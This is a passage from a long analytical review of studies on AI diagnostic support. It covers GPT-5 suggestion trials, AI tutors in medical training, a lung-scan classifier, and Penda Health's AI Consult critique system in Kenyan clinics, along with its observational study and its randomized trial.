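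Within the AI group, accuracy rose by 32 points after the suggestions appeared, but part of that rise comes from an unusually low start. The group's first answers were 12 points less accurate than the control group's, although randomization should have made the two similar. Participants who knew that suggestions were coming may have put less effort into their first answer. The 20-point difference between groups is therefore the safer estimate. The control group also finished more of its cases. Each participant was assigned ten, and the reported percentages fit 288 evaluations in the control group and 268 in the AI group, or about 65% and 51% of the assigned cases. The 20-point difference doesn't seem to depend on people who gave up early, because it was larger among participants who completed more than four cases and among those who completed all ten.

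When participants' first answers were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answers in only 85 of 178 cases (48%), compared with 64% in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. About 200 first answers in the AI group were wrong, so GPT-5 was right in 89% of the cases that participants missed, well above its overall accuracy of 77.1%. This is puzzling because a model normally does worse on the cases that people miss. The two accuracy figures may cover different mixes of cases.

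Only one of 69 initially correct responses became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This figure does not show how well participants resisted wrong advice, because the 69 must be all, or nearly all, of the group's correct first answers, including those for which GPT-5 was also right. In the accuracy formula, the misleading rate was about 1.5% and the correction rate about 44%.

Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that recognizing a correct suggestion may be a greater bottleneck than the model's accuracy. A critique might help with that problem. Someone who reads a rival list learns what else the patient could have, but not necessarily what is wrong with her own diagnosis, and she may need to know that before she gives it up. But a critique that named no new disease could not have raised top-3 accuracy directly, because a participant whose three diagnoses were all wrong would still have had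 to think of the correct one herself. About three quarters of first answers in the AI group contained no correct diagnosis.

The design also favored the AI group, which makes the gain hard to generalize to hospitals. The control group did not get a second look at its answers and had no competing resources, whereas physicians in the 2024 chatbot trial could use Google and medical reference sites. Participants were unpaid volunteers, and according to University Hospital, Lille, nobody formally verified their medical training. Each case presented curated information around a single diagnosis.

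### Questions against answers in medical training

The Chinese trial with medical students, by Fan and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing help with reasoning separately from supplied answers, though it measured learning. The students whose AI tutor gave no answers recorded their reasoning, including a ranking of possible diagnoses, in a table that went to the tutor. The tutor had the information it needed to critique this reasoning, but it replied with questions, such as what further history would help distinguish the diagnoses, and left the evaluation to the students.

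Bihorac reports success rates on the later test case of 24.6% with the tutor, 14.4% with answers on request and 9% without AI. If the 389 students analyzed were split about evenly among the three groups, these rates correspond to roughly 32, 19 and 12 students. On that assumption, the advantage of the tutor's questions over answers on request has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 20 percentage points. The advantage of answers on request over no AI has an interval of about −2 to 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

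The first comparison is also fragile because it rests on about 13 students, and the difference could be due entirely to dropout if weaker students left the tutor group more often than the other groups. With a single case, it is impossible to tell whether students learned to reason better in general or happened to practice something that case required. Even in the most successful group, about three quarters of students failed the case.

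The result is most useful to medical schools. For her own students, Bihorac would choose a tutor that lets them work through a case and then asks about the finding they overlooked. If a resident proposed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, for a woman with drooping eyelids, Bihorac might ask how the resident explains the eyelids. Hospitals need to know whether such questions improve diagnoses while the tool is in use. The result does not show this, because the students took their test without the tool.

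An AI that gives answers can also teach. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans. The AI, an image classifier rather than a language model, marked a suspicious nodule on the scan, gave a probability of cancer and listed seven measured features, such as size and density.

All the trainees heard a one-hour lecture, attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, and then classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly varied whether the AI was available during the workshop and during classification. The table's last column gives the accuracy of simulated three-person committees that decided by majority vote.

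| AI in the workshop | AI while classifying | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 88.8% |

Trainees who saw the AI's output only in the workshop were 3.2 points more accurate than those who never saw it (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), although both groups classified the scans without the AI. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans (83%) correctly.

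The second experiment tested whether people learn from an AI while using it. One group of trainees had the AI for the first 15 scans but not the last 15, on which they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had it. Another group saw only the marked nodule and the probability of cancer during the workshop, without the seven features, and scored 82.4%, which suggests that trainees can learn something from the AI's answer alone.

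These results are compatible with those of Fan and colleagues. In both studies, trainees who received answers learned at least as much as those who worked alone, and He and colleagues had no group that received only questions. The settings also differ in how easily a trainee could avoid thinking. The lung-scan trainees had to classify each image themselves while it stayed in view, whereas a student with a chatbot can request the diagnosis and barely read the case. The lung-scan trainees could also win a cash prize for accuracy, and they did not simply copy the AI. In the second experiment, they disagreed with the AI in 76% of the cases where it was wrong and 14% of those where it was right.

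The committee results bear on the value of second opinions. If three people have the same accuracy p and make errors independently, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For trainees without AI, this kind of calculation gives 75.6%, but their simulated committees reached only 70.5% because people tended to misread the same scans. Providing AI only in the workshop widened this gap slightly, from 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points. Providing it during classification narrowed the gap to 2.3 points, perhaps because the AI corrected mistakes that most trainees would otherwise have shared. But trainees who had AI only during classification also detected 8 percentage points fewer of the cancers. Their overall gain came from fewer false alarms, and a hospital might not accept more missed cancers in exchange.

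### Keeping the clinician's reasoning in use

Critique, like committing first, requires the physician to keep writing her own differentials, which may preserve her skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. It came from four Polish endoscopy centers that had introduced software to detect growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies performed without the software, 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the fall. The study also concerned spotting growths on a screen, and nobody has shown that software that critiqued the endoscopists' judgments would have prevented the decline.

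However, a critique may keep the physician focused on the diagnoses she has already considered. In the vignettes that Zöller and colleagues analyzed, an individual physician's list lacked the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases. In those cases, a model that only weighed the listed diagnoses could at best show her that none of them fit. She might then return to the patient's history with a better question, or settle for the least bad option. Tim Miller's criteria for good decision support include helping people identify options, so evaluative AI can also point out a missing diagnosis. But the physician could then accept that diagnosis as uncritically as any other suggestion.

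The model also has to see the physician's list to critique it, and the list can influence the model's own diagnoses. When real physicians' answers lacked the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o often left it out too. Lopez and colleagues extracted diagnoses only from the section of the reply headed as independent analysis, so their figures do not show whether a critique later in the reply might have exposed the omission. Still, a model that omits a diagnosis such as cholesterol embolism from its own list is unlikely to point out that the physician missed it.

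A two-pass design addresses much of this problem, because the software can use the model's saved list to find omissions in the physician's. It could first show her the findings she has not explained, so that she has a chance to work out the missing disease herself. If she is still stuck, it could then name the disease, which would limit the harm from her failing to think of it.

A critique can also be wrong. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomized 111 novice medical students and found that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If critiques affected physicians the same way, a few bad ones could cancel the benefit of many good ones. One of the planted errors in the Lahore trial shows how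 a critique might mislead. According to Bihorac, the patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerve and muscle. The AI's output suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in muscles, that the physicians had never been given. A critique could cite the same nonexistent test to argue against a correct diagnosis of myasthenia gravis. The physician could catch the error by checking the record, which is easier if the software links each finding to its source there.

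No published trial appears to have compared critique alone with a supplied differential among physicians using a language model. Randomized trials of language models are scarce in general. A review cited by Bentegeac and colleagues covered 4,609 clinical studies of the models and found only 19 randomized trials among those that used real-world data. AI Consult, the reviewing system in Kenyan clinics, offers evidence from practice, but a direct comparison would have to give physicians the same cases and vary only the form of the output. The critique could not name any disease that the physician had not listed, since both groups would otherwise receive new diagnoses. The researchers should also report separate results for cases in which the physician's first list already contained the right disease. Critique is most likely to do well in those cases, because she needs only to rank her own ideas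 correctly. When the disease is missing from her list, a supplied differential should work better.

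## A reviewing model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult in routine care to critique the record that a clinician writes during a visit. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a one-year internship. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call.

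### How AI Consult reviews a visit

The clinician does not have to ask for a review. As Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe, the software sends the record to GPT-4o each time she finishes one of five parts and moves to another field:

1. The main complaint and vital signs
2. The history and physical examination
3. The tests ordered and their results
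4. The diagnosis
5. The treatment

Each request starts a new conversation containing what the clinician has recorded so far and instructions for the part she has just finished. At the diagnosis stage, the instructions are to compare her diagnosis with the symptoms, examination and test results, taking local disease patterns into account. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

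| Color | Meaning at the diagnosis stage | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The diagnosis fits the record | A check mark |
| Yellow | The diagnosis is plausible but needs confirmation or more detail | A ringing bell, which she may open or ignore |
| Red | The diagnosis conflicts with the findings, or a critical diagnosis is missing | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing |

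After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave her decision unchanged. If she changes the record, the software sends it for review again.

Korom and colleagues describe a visit by a two-and-a-half-year-old who had vomited four times. The clinician recorded an inflamed throat and ordered a blood count and a test for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause of tonsillitis. The streptococcus test was negative. The blood count showed low hemoglobin and unusually small red cells, a pattern typical of iron deficiency. The clinician entered "acute bacterial tonsillitis" as the only diagnosis. When she left that field, a red pop-up appeared with a message that she had not addressed the anemia and a suggestion to order iron studies. She added iron deficiency anemia to her diagnoses.

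GPT-4o's review flagged what she had left out but nothing she had written, and her diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the final record despite the negative test. GPT-4o had received the diagnosis together with the findings, so content steering is one possible reason it did not flag the diagnosis.

AI Consult lets the clinician write first, then critiques the entry and displays its comments by severity. But this order holds only within each part of the record, because a comment on an early part can suggest a diagnosis before the clinician has written one. In one example from the instructions, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has a headache, blurred vision and very high blood pressure. The correct response names pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as soon as the clinician has entered the vital signs.

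Yellow notices work only if the clinician opens them. Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow notice advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### From a button to automatic alerts

The first version of Penda's tool, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback when the clinician pressed a button and chose what kind she wanted. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports that clinicians used it in 47% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of the records and judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of the reviewed visits, yet 67 of the 115 potentially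 harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final notes at least in part. The reviewers found no patient harmed as a result.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 responses from the same version and found none unsafe. At the panel's rate of 7.8%, the team would have found about eight, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups probably had different standards for what counts as harmful.

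Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run automatically. The designers first tried sending the record for review only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so the designers moved the review to the moment the clinician leaves each field in the record.

Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and the examples in them. Early versions gave red alerts for more missing details of the history than clinicians could realistically act on, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. The first interface showed only red alerts. Penda added yellow notices for less serious problems, and it added the green mark because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

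### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the automatic version of AI Consult in 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. After some clinicians left, 57 had it and 49 did not. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the records. The physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis covers March 1 onward, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

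| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month (95% confidence interval) | Relative reduction, main period (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Combining these figures with the relative reductions gives a fall in diagnostic errors from about 35% of visits to 29%, and in treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, cautions that such high starting rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions.

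When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether the diagnosis was an error only modestly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.23). Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. A more serious concern is that the physicians saw only the written record. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it by the end of the study, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported.

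The raters also judged the main diagnosis probably incorrect in 23.2% of visits with the tool and 26.5% without it. But they found a relevant additional diagnosis missing about equally often with and without the tool (27.0% and 26.7% of visits). The child's unlisted anemia was an omission of this kind, and the instructions require a red alert for it. The example shows what the tool can do in a single visit, but such omissions did not become rarer overall.

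The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. Patients' reports of how they felt afterward did not clearly differ between the groups. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physician raters. All but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

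### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. It could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool because the software also sent their records to GPT-4o and stored the responses without showing them.

At first, both groups left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, so the pop-ups were changing little even though clinicians had to acknowledge them. Penda's staff observed visits at the clinics and found that the responses often arrived too late because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote up the visit after the patient had collected the medicine. Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to record their decisions before acting on them.

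From March, respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and offered individual coaching. Penda also told clinicians how their left-in-red rate ranked among their peers', which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved did worse again toward the end of the study.

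A lower rate does not necessarily mean better care, since GPT-4o decides whether an alert has been resolved and a clinician can sometimes clear it by adding a sentence to her note. But the colors did track quality as judged by the physicians, who found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits in which the diagnosis was left red, 35% of those left yellow and still 21% of those left green.

Over time, clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer initial red alerts. The share of visits in which GPT-4o's first response to any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The clinicians had evidently learned to avoid the alerts, but they may have done so by getting better at diagnosis and treatment, or at writing what GPT-4o checks for. Nobody tested them with the tool switched off, so it is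 unclear whether they gained a lasting skill.

### Deaths and safety reports

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and five about other patients. Two of the patients died.

One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician did not have the tool. GPT-4o had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the software did not display them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. Several red alerts recommended reassessing the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because this happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

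In hindsight, the reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had been able to see the alerts and had followed them. Nearly half of all visits had a red alert at the time, so an alert in a fatal case is weaker evidence than it might seem, although repeated warnings about the right organs are stronger evidence than a single one.

In three other cases AI Consult failed to prevent an error. In one of them, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm. But cases were reported only when a member of staff raised a concern, so the reports would not include any harm that nobody connected with the visit.

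### The randomized trial

In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an independently funded trial of the same tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures.

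| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better-rated diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better-rated treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

Michigan Public reports the main result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with AI Consult.

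The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. It is reasonable because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across clinics. In Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If officers with the tool worked more often in clinics where treatment tends to fail, the raw totals would hide a benefit. But a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is weak evidence that the tool prevented failures. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

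The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits and scored the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. As in the 2025 study, the ratings measure what clinicians wrote. Officers could copy parts of GPT-4o's suggestions into their notes, which could improve the record more than the care. Several more direct measures of care showed no clear difference. With the tool, officers correctly used or withheld antibiotics for 42% of feverish patients and diagnosed malnutrition in 38% of eligible children. Without it, the figures were 46% and 36%.

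The panel separately examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' decisions about the advice justified in only 28% of cases. Officers' underuse of good advice was therefore a bigger problem than their acceptance of bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, unlike Penda in the main period of the 2025 study.

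Six patients died during the trial. Independent reviewers found that AI Consult had not caused any of the deaths or hospitalizations and that clinicians had managed all these cases appropriately. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The later study may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers in the group without AI Consult had probably just spent weeks using it. If they had learned from its alerts, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

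The Gates Foundation funded the trial and had no role in its design, analysis or publication. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing AI Consult but took no part in the trial. Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness of Penda, who led the 2025 study, were among the trial's authors and hold stock options in the company.

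### Why a conclusive trial would need so many patients

Bilal Mateen, an author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are too rare in primary care and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A standard formula shows why the number is so large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

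n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which requires about 2,300 patients per group according to the formula. They aimed for 9,000 in total, partly because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and some patients would drop out. Detecting a 23% reduction, from 2% to 1.54%, would require about 12,900 per group, or about 43,000 in total with the same allowances.

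That is still far below 139,000, which must refer to a smaller reduction or a rarer event. The researchers write that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death would take more than 100,000 patients. These events affected 0.37% of patients without the tool. To detect a 23% reduction, the formula gives roughly 140,000 patients in total, before any allowance for clustering or dropout. The researchers decided against extending the trial because of the cost and logistics.

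### What a comparison with no AI leaves open

Both studies compared AI Consult with an ordinary electronic record. Clinicians with the tool wrote their own answer first and then received a critique from a language model, which interrupted them only for serious problems. Any of these features could have produced the better ratings, and some could have been useless or harmful. A list of rival diagnoses from GPT-4o might have worked just as well.

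Part of the benefit may not have required a language model. Many of GPT-4o's comments remind the clinician to record a vital sign or a detail of the history, which simpler software can also do. When Penda introduced fixed reminders for some common conditions in 2019 and 2020, along with other improvements, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year.

Comparisons over time are no more conclusive. Clinicians used the 2024 version in about half of consultations, which fits other evidence that clinicians often do not ask for help. The 2025 version reviewed every visit automatically, but Penda changed the instructions, the length of the responses and the alerts at the same time. The larger effect after the first month of the 2025 study is equally hard to attribute to any one cause, because the software became faster, the thresholds improved, coaching began and clinicians gained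 experience.

Penda could separate some of these effects by giving every clinician the same model and varying one feature at a time. It could randomly assign clinicians to see yellow comments as either a bell or a pop-up, or have GPT-4o assess the patient before it receives the clinician's diagnosis. Detecting differences in physicians' ratings or in the share of advice that clinicians follow would take far fewer patients than detecting differences in hospitalizations or deaths.
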